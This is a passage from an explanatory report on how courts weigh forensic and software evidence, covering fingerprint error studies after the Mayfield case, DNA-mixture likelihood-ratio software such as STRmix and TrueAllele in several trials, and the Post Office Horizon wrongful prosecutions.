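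Moses also knew the FBI's answer, which weakens that last argument. He later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" after he had found eight points. His mistake shows that the error could happen without loyalty to colleagues, but it doesn't rule out an effect from knowing the earlier answer. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, an earlier answer made people accept a pair more readily, whoever had supposedly given it. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review. He also said that in thousands of identifications since he became unit chief in 2001, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, so either the first examiners were almost never wrong or the verifiers were catching very few of their mistakes.

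### Mayfield's religion

Mayfield was a Muslim convert married to an Egyptian immigrant, and he had represented in a child custody dispute a man who was later convicted in a terrorism case. The examiners knew none of this when they made and verified the match. Their records showed his name, his old arrest and his army service. The Office of the Inspector General therefore concluded that his religion had played no part in the original error.

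By the time the "negativo" arrived, investigators had told the laboratory these facts. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have revisited the match more sceptically if it had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a dull and harmless character in American advertisements. The office concluded that the laboratory did not do so mainly because the prints were so similar and it was overconfident in its staff, but that Mayfield's religion and his legal client had probably contributed.

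It also found that his religion did not improperly influence the investigation outside the laboratory, though one prosecutor called his beliefs a "mildly corroborating factor". Agents expected the bombers to be Muslims, so a detective could defend giving his religion some weight. But his religion had no bearing on whether the ridges in the two prints agreed, which was the question the Spanish police had raised.

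### Experiments on working examiners

Two small experiments tested whether examiners stand by their own conclusions when they are told something different about the case. In one, Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in an earlier case, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. The Psychologist reported that only one expert still called the prints a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

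That was a strong suggestion, so Dror and Charlton tried a milder one the same year. They gave six experts eight pairs each, again from the experts' own past cases. Four pairs came with a misleading hint, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The experts reversed 17% of their earlier judgments after such hints, a figure that *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* and many other papers repeat.

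The 17% is four reversals in 24 judgments. The experts made six reversals in all, so the other two came among the 24 pairs with no hint. The difference between four and two could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the conclusion that examiners are sometimes inconsistent at least as strongly as the conclusion that outside information sways them. According to The Scotsman, four of the six experts changed their minds at least once, and one did so three times.

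*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested the influence of the computer's ranking in a much larger experiment. The researchers added 3,680 candidate lists to the ordinary work of 23 examiners, who did not know they were being studied. The lists had 10 or 20 candidates and came from 160 latent prints of low or medium quality. Most lists contained no match, as in real casework. In the rest, the researchers put the matching print at or near the top for some examiners and at or near the bottom for others.

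The position of the matching print in the candidate list affected how often examiners missed it. When they identified the wrong person, they tended to choose someone near the top, even if the right print was further down. They also spent more time on whichever print came first. Changing the scores beside the candidates had no such effect. Dror and colleagues published the journal version in 2012, and it led some examiners to propose shuffling the lists and hiding the scores.

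In ordinary work, it makes sense to look most closely at the top of the list, because the FBI's top-scoring candidate was the person identified in more than 80% of the searches that produced an identification. Shuffling the list removes that information. That loss would be justified if it prevented many false identifications, but on this evidence hiding the scores alone would achieve little. The ranking can't explain the Mayfield error, because the examiner passed over higher-ranked candidates.

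### From infallibility to measured error rates

Two months before the Madrid bombings, a Boston court freed Stephan Cowans, who had served six and a half years for shooting a police officer. DNA tests showed that he was not the gunman, and the police then admitted that the fingerprint match was wrong. *More than Zero* (2005), a law article on fingerprint errors, describes him as the first person convicted on fingerprint evidence to be cleared by DNA. Several experts, including some working for the defence, had endorsed that match too.

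Examiners could still maintain that such errors were human and that the method, properly applied, had an error rate of zero or nearly zero. No one can test this claim, because the method consists largely of an examiner's judgment. An FBI unit chief had testified in 2002 that the bureau made an erroneous identification about once every 11 years. But he could count only the errors that somebody had discovered, and the one in Mayfield's case was discovered because the Spanish police found the right man.

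In 2009 the National Academies published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, which called claims of a zero error rate scientifically implausible. The examiners' professional association promptly advised its members not to claim "100% infallibility". A month later the association wrote to a senator that worries about bias were based on "poorly structured" research, according to slides by the psychologist Itiel Dror. This criticism was partly fair, because the early experiments were small.

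The best answer to both sides was to test examiners on prints whose owners the researchers knew. An FBI committee recommended such a test after the Mayfield case, and Ulery and colleagues published the results in 2011. The National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* reports that the 169 examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of pairs from the same finger. Only five examiners made a false identification, and 85% wrongly excluded at least one true match.

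In a 2016 report, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology accepted fingerprint comparison as a scientifically valid method but warned that errors were probably more common than jurors expected. Allowing for chance, the council estimated that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on an FBI study, and 1 in 18 based on a smaller study by Miami-Dade police. Clerical mistakes may account for most of the errors in the Miami-Dade study.

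Examiners can fairly say that trained comparison is very accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dusting for Fingerprints* describes a test in which 37 experts wrongly matched only 0.68% of pairs that the researchers had chosen because they looked alike. The Australian passport officers whom White and colleagues tested were wrong on about half of their lists of faces. A court that gave an examiner's identification no more weight than a passport officer's choice of face would be relying on it far too little.

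Those tests did not settle whether examiners remain accurate when comparing the similar prints from different people that today's larger databases produce. Hicklin and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), using pairs drawn from searches of the FBI's current system. In 14,224 answers, the 156 examiners wrongly matched 0.2% of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the pairs from the same finger. The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had become more common.

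| Test | Examiners | Different people, wrongly matched | Same finger, wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, 2011 | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Hicklin and colleagues, 2025 | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% |

The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable because the 2025 figures are based on all answers, including "inconclusive" and "no value". Examiners chose one of those two for about a third of the pairs from the same finger. The 2025 rates rise to about 0.3% for false matches and 6% for false exclusions among definite answers only.

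The 0.2% also rests on only about two dozen errors, most of them made by one participant. A defendant would want to know how accurate his own examiner is, and an average doesn't measure that. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the 150 latent prints came from just 23 people. The participants knew they were being tested and may have been more careful than usual, but they also lacked the second examiner who checks an identification in a good laboratory.

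The rate is also for a single comparison, while a search produces many, so the risk adds up as it does with a long list of faces. If an examiner has a 0.2% chance of wrongly matching each of 20 candidates, and the right person isn't on the list, the chance of at least one false match is about 4%. The true figure is probably lower for most examiners, because candidates further down the list look less like the latent print and one person made so many of the errors in the test.

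A blind second opinion should reduce the risk of a false identification much further. No two examiners made the same false identification in either the 2011 or the 2025 test, but four experts did in Mayfield's case. If each had had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of that mistake, all four would have made it once in a trillion such cases. Their judgments were far from independent, because they compared the same unusually similar prints and three of them knew an earlier examiner's conclusion. An examiner who hadn't known that conclusion might still have been fooled, but the Spanish examiners knew it and rejected the match anyway.

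Missed matches are much more common than false ones, and many of them happen before an examiner sees the right print. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, summarises a study in which examiners searched a database for the owners of test prints. They made no false identifications, and only two wrong exclusions when the search returned the right person. They found no match for 41% of the test prints, although all the owners were in the database. Newer software can do far better on some prints. Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy* describes a federal test in which the best algorithm left the right finger out of its top five in only about 2% of searches. A detective who already has a suspect should still ask an examiner to compare the prints directly.

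## Software that interprets DNA mixtures

A swab from the grip of a gun may hold DNA from five people. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a NIST review (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), compares reading such a mixture to separating fingerprints that lie on top of one another. Crime laboratories now use software to interpret these mixtures. The two best-known programs are STRmix, from public laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia, and TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics.

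### Why a mixture is hard to read

A forensic DNA test examines a set of places on the chromosomes, called loci, where people differ in how many times a short sequence repeats. Laboratories label each version, or allele, by its number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent and so has at most two at a locus. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and a machine draws a chart with a peak for each allele. Three or four peaks at several loci mean that at least two people left DNA.

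The chart doesn't show which peaks belong together. Peaks at 12, 14, 16 and 17 could come from one person with 12 and 14 and another with 16 and 17, but there are two other ways to pair them. Peak heights help with the pairing if one person left much more DNA than the other. When two people share an allele, both add to the same peak.

Small samples make all this worse. In the 1990s a laboratory needed thousands of cells, usually from a visible stain, but now a few skin cells are enough. With so little DNA, an allele may fail to show up (drop-out) or a stray one may appear (drop-in). Copying the DNA also produces small false peaks, called stutter, next to real ones, so a faint peak may be the only trace of a second person or a by-product of the first person's DNA.

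### What the likelihood ratio means

Both programs report a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose a victim has alleles 12 and 14, and a sample from her clothing shows four clear peaks at 12, 14, 16 and 17. If there were two contributors, the other one must have 16 and 17. The suspect does, so the top of the ratio is 1. If 10% of the alleles in the population are 16s and 20% are 17s, a random person has that pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. Ten independent loci of the same strength would give 25^10, or about 95 trillion.

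Real charts are rarely so clear. The programs therefore try a huge number of combinations of profiles, weight each by how well it explains the peaks and their heights, and calculate the ratio from the weights.

The ratio says how far to move from the odds that the other evidence supports:

odds after the DNA result = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 10,000 and the police found the man by searching a database. If he was one of about 100,000 people who could have left the DNA, the odds that he left it were 1 to 100,000 before the result and are 1 to 10 after it, a chance of about 9%. If a witness and a phone record had already raised the odds to 1 to 10, the result raises them to 1,000 to 1.

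A common mistake is to read a ratio of 10,000 as odds of 10,000 to 1 that the man left the DNA, or that he is guilty. Judges make this mistake too. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, described the ratio as comparing "the probability that a given individual was a contributor" with the probability that somebody else was. Those are the odds after taking the DNA result into account, which no program can calculate from the DNA alone. Judge Lemieux (2025) quoted the description without correcting it in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a ruling that admitted STRmix evidence in a prosecution for four murders.

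Even a correct likelihood ratio concerns only whose DNA is in the sample, not how it got there. A person can pick up a stranger's skin cells in a handshake and leave them on a door handle. Butler and colleagues point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can give similar ratios, though the bloodstain may be far more informative about the crime.

### Why the programs deserve some trust

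Laboratories can test these programs on mixtures they have made themselves, checking the results against a mathematical limit on the ratios for people who did not contribute. The ratio is the chance of a result if the suspect contributed, divided by its chance if an unknown person did instead. Multiplying the ratio by the second chance therefore gives the first. Adding up these products for every result that a sample without the suspect's DNA could produce gives the average ratio for people who did not contribute. That average is at most 1, because the chances of different results can't add up to more than 1. No more than one in 10,000 of these people should therefore have a ratio of 10,000 or higher.

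This guarantee holds only if the program's assumptions about stutter, drop-out and other effects are right, and the tests check whether they are. The FBI tested STRmix on 277 mixtures of two to five people. According to Lemieux, 0.1% of non-contributors had a ratio above 1 (a false inclusion), and 6.1% of true contributors had a ratio below 1 (a false exclusion). False inclusions rose to 1.7% when the FBI assumed one contributor too many. He also cites a 2021 study by Riman and colleagues with 1.35% false inclusions and 2.07% false exclusions. For four-person mixtures, false inclusions reached 2.76%.

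Those percentages overstate the danger to an innocent defendant, because a ratio of 3 counts as a false inclusion but is very weak evidence. A ratio in the millions for the wrong person would be far more serious, but should be correspondingly rare.

The results are also repeatable. In the Caneiro hearing, a defence lawyer reran an earlier analysis on a laptop with the same settings and got identical figures. On a pair of jeans with plenty of DNA, one laboratory's STRmix result agreed with another's result from traditional methods. Human judgement had a much worse record. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST, 2017) describes early methods for complex mixtures as subjective, poorly defined and untested. A court that rejected all software results and returned to those methods would rely too little on a better tool.

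Unlike with the other tools discussed here, laboratories can also estimate this software's error in advance for a particular kind of sample. If the evidence is a three-person mixture in which the suspect's share would be 10%, a laboratory can mix volunteers' DNA in those proportions and count the software's mistakes. A police department could hardly run such a test for a single dark frame from a shop's camera. A laboratory can therefore limit its trust in the results to the range of samples it has tested.

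### How far the testing reaches

PCAST drew such a line in its 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, and restated it in a 2017 addendum. It judged that published studies supported the software for mixtures of three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The original wording also required enough DNA for the method, according to advisers to a Washington, DC, laboratory (DFS Science Advisory Board, *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report*). The software might also work well outside that range, but few studies had tested it there. Those with four or five contributors often used only a few sets of people, sometimes just one set, so they barely tested how the software performs when contributors share many alleles.

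PCAST also consulted the rival developers. John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that the software needed testing on each kind of mixture. Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics said that testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his software's likelihood ratio to implicate the wrong person. The council was rightly unpersuaded, because only tests can show whether the model's assumptions about DNA are correct.

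The STRmix developers responded by compiling 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, each with DNA from three to six people, and running more than 28 million comparisons with people who had not contributed. Up to about 2,800 non-contributors could have had likelihood ratios above 10,000 by chance. In a later paper cited by Lemieux, the developers reported that every non-contributor with a ratio that high shared many alleles with the mixture. This reply addresses much of PCAST's complaint about the number of contributors. It is less help to a defendant who supposedly contributed 1% of the DNA, unless the laboratory in his case has tested similar mixtures.

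NIST published its final review in December 2024. In it, Butler and colleagues call this kind of software the best available tool for mixtures, provided that tests on known samples of similar complexity support its use in the case at hand. But they found that the public test data aren't detailed enough for an outsider to judge how reliable the practice is. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data in private. The reviewers declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

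They also gave up on reaching an overall verdict about reliability, partly because no sample has a single true likelihood ratio; the number depends on the model and the assumptions. Tests can show how often a program gives high ratios for people whose DNA isn't in the sample, but they can't show that 1.15 million was a correct ratio and 400,000 wasn't.

Lemieux, after twelve days of testimony and argument, was more satisfied. He treated the laboratories' tests as independent of the developers because the analysts who ran them are employees with no stake in the product. That is true of most of the analysts individually, but a laboratory that found a serious fault might have to reopen its own old cases. Part of the gap in the public record exists because journals rarely publish another test of a program they have already covered, but laboratories could put the data online themselves.

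### The Hillary case

In October 2011 somebody strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in his home in Potsdam, New York. The police suspected Oral "Nick" Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with them. They took dozens of DNA samples. Testing excluded Hillary as a contributor to every sample that allowed a comparison except one, a mixture from under the boy's left fingernails. The state police laboratory could not reach a conclusion about that mixture.

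In 2013 the laboratory sent its data to Cybergenetics for analysis with TrueAllele. The trial judge calls the results inconclusive (Catena, 2016, *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary*), while Perlin (2016) says in *Fighting for DNA Justice* that they showed no statistical connection to Hillary. Prosecutors then turned to Buckleton, whose STRmix analysis gave a likelihood ratio of 526,000, or at least 335,000 after allowing for uncertainty, according to the software's developers (STRmix, *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*).

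The programs seem to have worked from slightly different data. Perlin describes 26 tests of the fingernail sample and a second contributor with about 5% of the DNA. The STRmix account describes three copies of the profile and a second contributor with about 1%. When the share is that small, the result depends mostly on how a program treats faint or missing peaks.

The earlier example can show how much that matters. The victim still has 12 and 14, but now the chart has only one other peak, at 16. The suspect has 16 and 17, so if he contributed, his 17 must have dropped out. Let 12 and 14 each make up 20% of the alleles in the population, and assume no drop-in. If each of the second person's alleles has a 50% chance of dropping out, the top of the ratio is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For an unknown person it is

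The total is 0.0725, which is the sum of 0.0075 for two 16s, 0.04 for a 16 with a 12 or 14 hidden under the victim's peaks, and 0.025 for a 16 with another allele that dropped out.

The ratio is about 3.4, which supports the suspect having contributed. If the chance of drop-out is 10%, the same chart gives a ratio of about 1, which supports neither side. If it is 1%, the ratio is about 0.1, which is evidence that he did not contribute. Over four such loci, the first assumption would give a ratio of about 140 and the last about 1/7,000.

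STRmix also ignores peaks below a threshold height that the laboratory sets, whereas TrueAllele uses the fainter ones as well. In *The People v. John Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022), then New York's chief judge, upheld a finding that this practice is generally accepted. At the state police's threshold of 50 units, eleven alleles in the fingernail sample corresponded to Hillary's and no peak was left unexplained. Perlin published STRmix calculations at other thresholds:

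| Threshold (units) | Ratio with the STRmix developers' choice of peaks | Ratio with all stutter peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 15.5 million | 69,200 |
| 60 | 250 | 1,660 |
| 70 | 30 | 51 |
| 80 | 0 | 9 |

Perlin sells the competing product, so he had an incentive to pick an embarrassing comparison. The zeros are also weaker evidence in Hillary's favor than they look. A lower threshold lets in faint peaks, and Buckleton had set the drop-in rate to zero, so a single stray peak that fitted neither the boy nor Hillary would have been enough to rule Hillary out. According to Perlin, the developers later ran the data at 30 units and had to assume more contributors before the ratio implicated Hillary again. But nobody should be convicted on a result that moves from 250 to 15.5 million when the threshold drops by 10 units.

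Catena accepted that STRmix was reliable in general. He excluded the result because the state police laboratory had never tested the program on its own samples, and Buckleton had borrowed settings from elsewhere. Buckleton acknowledged this and agreed that testing in the same laboratory was best practice. At the prosecution's request, he had also calculated a simpler match statistic of 39 million, which he said overstated the evidence. Catena excluded that figure too. Catena refused to reconsider in early September 2016 and acquitted Hillary on September 28 (Cybergenetics, *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge*, 2016).

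### How many people are in the sample

An analyst has to enter the number of contributors to a DNA mixture before STRmix can calculate anything. In 2023 New York police found a loaded pistol in a bag in the boot of a car that Marvin Chartelain had been driving. The city's laboratory does not interpret mixtures of five or more people, because too many of the results would be wrong. Two of the three swabs from the gun were such mixtures. An analyst estimated that the third had three contributors, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 1.15 million for Chartelain.

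His lawyer argued that the third swab might also have had five contributors. According to the laboratory error rates the defence presented, recorded in *People v Chartelain* (Gopee, 2025), the estimated number of contributors is wrong for about 17% of three-person mixtures, 46% of four-person mixtures and 87% of five-person mixtures. About 17.5% of five-person mixtures look like three-person mixtures. If the third swab was as likely to have five contributors as three before the analyst examined it, and we ignore the possibility of four, the chance that it had five is 0.175 ÷ (0.175 + 0.83), or about 17%.

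A 2023 study by Hicklin and colleagues, which sent 29 mixtures to 134 analysts, is somewhat more reassuring. About 79% of the estimates of the number of contributors were correct, and most of the wrong ones were too high, which distorts the likelihood ratio less than an estimate that is too low. In December 2025, the court in Gopee refused a hearing and left the matter to cross-examination. That was defensible, since nothing specific showed that this analyst had miscounted, but it relies on lawyers and jurors handling the numbers well. The court's own opinion gives the chance that a six-person mixture passes for a smaller one with 13 loci as "0.9999 percent", when the figure is a probability of 0.9999, or 99.99%.

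### Coding errors and access to the source code

A program can also have coding errors even if its model is sound. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that an error in STRmix had affected DNA results in 60 criminal cases. The figure doesn't show how many of the ratios changed enough to matter. Lemieux writes that tests on known samples have revealed every STRmix coding error so far. A criminologist at California's justice department found three by working through the program's printed calculations by hand.

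Defence lawyers also want to read the code. Prosecutors in New Jersey accused Corey Pickett and another man of firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a 10-year-old girl. DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, but TrueAllele linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns, the Associated Press (2021) reported. Perlin testified that the source code was a trade secret, and the trial judge refused to let the defence see it.

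The appeal court overruled him in February 2021 and held that an independent expert could examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case*, 2021). Judge Fasciale wrote that such a review is "critical when determining reliability" where a person's liberty is at stake, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. The court did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable. Several briefs on Pickett's side had cited problems with STRmix, and STRmix (2021) replied that some of their claims were incorrect.

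Perlin responds to demands for the source code by saying that Cybergenetics already gives the other side its mathematics and a copy of the software to test. Testing is probably the better way to find an error that affects ordinary samples, but reading the code is more likely to reveal one that appears only under a rare combination of inputs, which the defendant's case might involve.

In the Caneiro case, two defence experts were able to examine the STRmix code. One had three days with it and mostly criticised the documentation. The other looked only at the code's general quality and called it "quite good". Neither found a critical flaw, but they didn't run the code step by step, so their review provides little evidence about rare errors.

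## The Post Office prosecutions and the Horizon accounting system

Horizon, which British post offices began using in 1999, was accounting software, not AI, and it did not identify people or predict anything. It kept a running total of each branch's sales and payments, and showed how much cash and stock the branch should have. For more than a decade the Post Office and the courts treated that figure as fact, and courts convicted hundreds of people over money that had never gone missing.

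The Horizon defendants needed simpler evidence than the program source code that Corey Pickett's lawyers sought in New Jersey. They needed the supplier's own records of known faults, but most of them never learned that these records existed.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a statutory inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that "many hundreds" of people were wrongly convicted and that the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. The inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The Post Office itself prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024). Public prosecutors brought other cases, including those in Scotland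 and Northern Ireland.

### From a shortfall to a prosecution

Independent operators called subpostmasters ran most branches, often inside their own shops. At the end of each accounting period, they counted the cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If Horizon showed £30,000 and the branch had £26,000, there was a shortfall of £4,000. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office expected them to make up any shortfall Horizon showed.

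A fault discovered at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk shows how a false shortfall could arise. Each counter in a branch kept a copy of the records and sent changes to the other counters. When this copying failed, Horizon could record the same transfer of cash twice. If a clerk moved £4,000 from one till to another and the software recorded its arrival twice, the accounts would show £4,000 more than the branch actually held.

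An operator who couldn't pay still had to declare that the cash matched before she could start the next accounting period. Many made a false declaration, which is the crime of false accounting, and hoped the error would correct itself. English law allows private prosecutions, so the Post Office could investigate and prosecute a case in which it was also the supposed victim.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000. She followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) records that the Post Office's investigator later reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, but dropped the charge after she agreed to plead guilty to false accounting and repay the money.

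Guilty pleas like hers meant courts often never examined the software. Kamran Ashraf, whose London branch had a £25,000 shortfall, went to prison after his solicitor advised him to plead guilty, partly to spare his pregnant wife further investigation (The Justice Gap's *‘Profoundly disturbing’ human impact of Horizon IT scandal laid bare*).

Even a mostly reliable system would have made these prosecutions dangerous. Suppose that in a given year, software faults cause a large false shortfall in 24 of 12,000 branches, and theft causes a real one in another 24. Horizon is then right for 99.8% of branches, and a witness could honestly call it reliable, but half of the operators under suspicion are innocent.

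The Post Office's expert made a more elaborate version of this mistake in the High Court in 2019. He spread the known faults across about three million monthly branch accounts and concluded that they were very unlikely to explain any particular claimant's losses. The judge rejected the argument. The claimants had joined the case because they had losses they couldn't explain, so they were not a random sample of operators.

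### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in June 2005 and soon had shortfalls. She suspected her staff at first. When auditors arrived in January 2008, about £74,000 was missing according to Horizon, and she admitted covering up the gap in her accounts. She pleaded guilty to false accounting but denied theft, and a jury at Guildford Crown Court tried her for it in October 2010.

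Misra's lawyers hired Charles McLachlan, a computing expert, to find out whether Horizon could have caused the losses. He asked to see Fujitsu's log of known errors, the changes it had made to the software and how the Post Office reconciled branch accounts centrally. The defence also asked for the full transaction records but received only about one year's worth of the two and a half years in question, and McLachlan never got the access he needed to the fault records. Her lawyers asked the court more than once to stop the case because of the missing disclosure, but the judges refused.

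The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a senior engineer at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, as a witness. Jenkins accepted that the system had had faults. He described the one at Callendar Square but said that Fujitsu had fixed it in 2006 and that he had found no sign of it in the West Byfleet records. The prosecutor argued that Misra would have noticed a real computer problem.

McLachlan could offer only possible explanations, because he had not seen the records that might have confirmed one. The jury therefore had to choose between an engineer who knew the system well and an outsider who was partly guessing. Misra's earlier lies in the accounts also hurt her case, though an innocent operator facing a false shortfall had much the same reason as a thief to lie about it.

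The judge told the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money. The prosecution had not traced the cash or shown that she had spent it or used it to pay off debts. He asked the jurors whether they accepted that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of branches. They convicted her, and he sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

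Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* describes how the Post Office sent people to prison to make an example of them, citing Misra's case. After the verdict, the Post Office's head of criminal law wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would deter other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

### What the jury did not hear

Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu had found a fault in Horizon Online, the version that replaced the original system in 2010. At about 60 branches, a discrepancy had disappeared from the accounts at the counter but remained in the central records, so the operator would believe that the branch had balanced. Notes of a meeting between Fujitsu and the Post Office recorded that the fault could affect court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". One remedy the two companies discussed was for Fujitsu to alter the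 branches' figures itself.

Jenkins wrote a report on this fault in late September 2010. Documents shown to the inquiry indicate that a Post Office lawyer on Misra's case received it three days before the trial began. The lawyer has denied concealing it.

The fault can't have caused Misra's shortfalls, which arose on the older version. But it was directly relevant to the prosecutor's argument that an operator would notice a computer problem. Fujitsu also had evidence about the older version. One of its engineers had written in 2006 that the problem behind the Callendar Square fault had existed for years and affected several branches most weeks. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses.

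In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, advised that Jenkins had failed to mention faults he knew about in his evidence and that the Post Office should not use him as an expert again. The Post Office's *Disclosure note in relation to the context for ‘The Clarke Advice’* shows that the advice was still being disclosed in late 2020, during the appeals, nearly a decade after Misra had served her sentence. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him, and he denied misleading the court.

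Clarke had also advised the Post Office to tell defendants about known faults where the legal test for disclosure was met. The review of past convictions that followed went back only to 1 January 2010, because the faults under discussion were thought to affect only Horizon Online (Post Office's *Updated disclosure note in relation to the context for “The Clarke Advice”*). That was a poor reason to leave out older cases, because the Post Office had just learned that its main expert had not told courts everything he knew, which cast doubt on his evidence about both versions of Horizon.

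### The presumption that a computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer record as evidence in an English criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement, and Parliament did so in 1999 (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless somebody produced evidence that it might not have been.

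The Law Commission had practical reasons. Computers were becoming too complex to examine for every case, and a person with a printout from somebody else's computer might have no way of proving that the computer had worked properly. The commission also thought that section 69 missed the main danger, which was people typing in wrong data. It relied on the view that most errors made by the computer itself were immediately obvious. That was plausible for a machine that crashed or printed nonsense, but a false shortfall on Horizon looked like a real one. The Post Office was among the organisations that had told the commission the old rule was too strict.

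In principle, a defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly by showing that it may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But the best evidence of Horizon's faults was in Fujitsu's records. Defendants needed those records to raise a doubt about the system, and they struggled to persuade judges to give them access without already having a specific reason to doubt it.

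The Court of Appeal later found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. The presumption made this easier but didn't require it. Prosecutors still had a duty to disclose evidence that would help the defence. In Misra's case, they had also called an engineer to vouch for the system.

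The old rule, section 69, might not have protected her either. In 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective with no computing expertise to testify that a shop's till system was reliable, so the test was not demanding. Fujitsu employees kept signing statements that closely followed the wording of section 69 long after its repeal. A requirement to certify the system would probably have produced more of these statements, so it would have been much more useful to require the fault records to be handed over.

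There is a good case for keeping some presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice points out that courts use computer evidence in large numbers of driving cases, and the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's concern that proving every device worked could slow cases down. Innocent defendants rely on computer records too. Angela Lipps's bank records helped free her, and under section 69 a defendant in her position would have needed to show that the bank's computers were working.

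### Why the Post Office defended Horizon

Uncritical trust in computers explains only part of the Post Office's behaviour. Some of its employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could be wrong, but the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry put it.

Money was one reason. An operator who paid £4,000 to cover a false shortfall was paying the Post Office for a loss it had never suffered. Second Sight, the forensic accountants the Post Office had hired to investigate, asked whether such unexplained sums had ended up in the Post Office's profits. The Post Office dismissed the firm in 2015, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

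The consequences of admitting a fault also grew with every case. In 2000 it would have meant correcting some accounts, but by 2010 it would have meant reopening ten years of convictions and repaying many people. This helps to explain why the Post Office spent more than £300,000 suing Lee Castleton, an operator in Bridlington, over a shortfall that Computer Weekly puts at £35,000. Spending that much made no sense as debt collection, but it might have seemed worthwhile as a way to discourage others from blaming Horizon. In another early dispute, an independent expert found problems with the system, and the Post Office paid the operator and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

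The agreement kept that finding from other operators, many of whom believed they were alone. Martin Griffiths, who ran a branch in Ellesmere Port, repeatedly called the helpline about his shortfalls. His family told the inquiry that the helpline made him feel he was the only one with the problem. He later took his own life. The Justice Gap reports that many other operators had the same complaint.

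This isolation also weakened the operators' defence in court. One operator who blames the computer may sound like a thief making an excuse, but a hundred independent reports of the same problem are good evidence of a fault. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see how many operators had reported problems. Complaints had begun almost as soon as branches started using Horizon.

The Post Office also depended on Fujitsu to tell it whether Horizon worked. Its investigators had to ask Fujitsu for the full transaction records, and the contract limited how many requests they could make without paying extra, so the Post Office often prosecuted without the records. When a defendant challenged Horizon, the Post Office asked for a witness from Fujitsu, which knew the most about the system but also had a valuable contract to protect.

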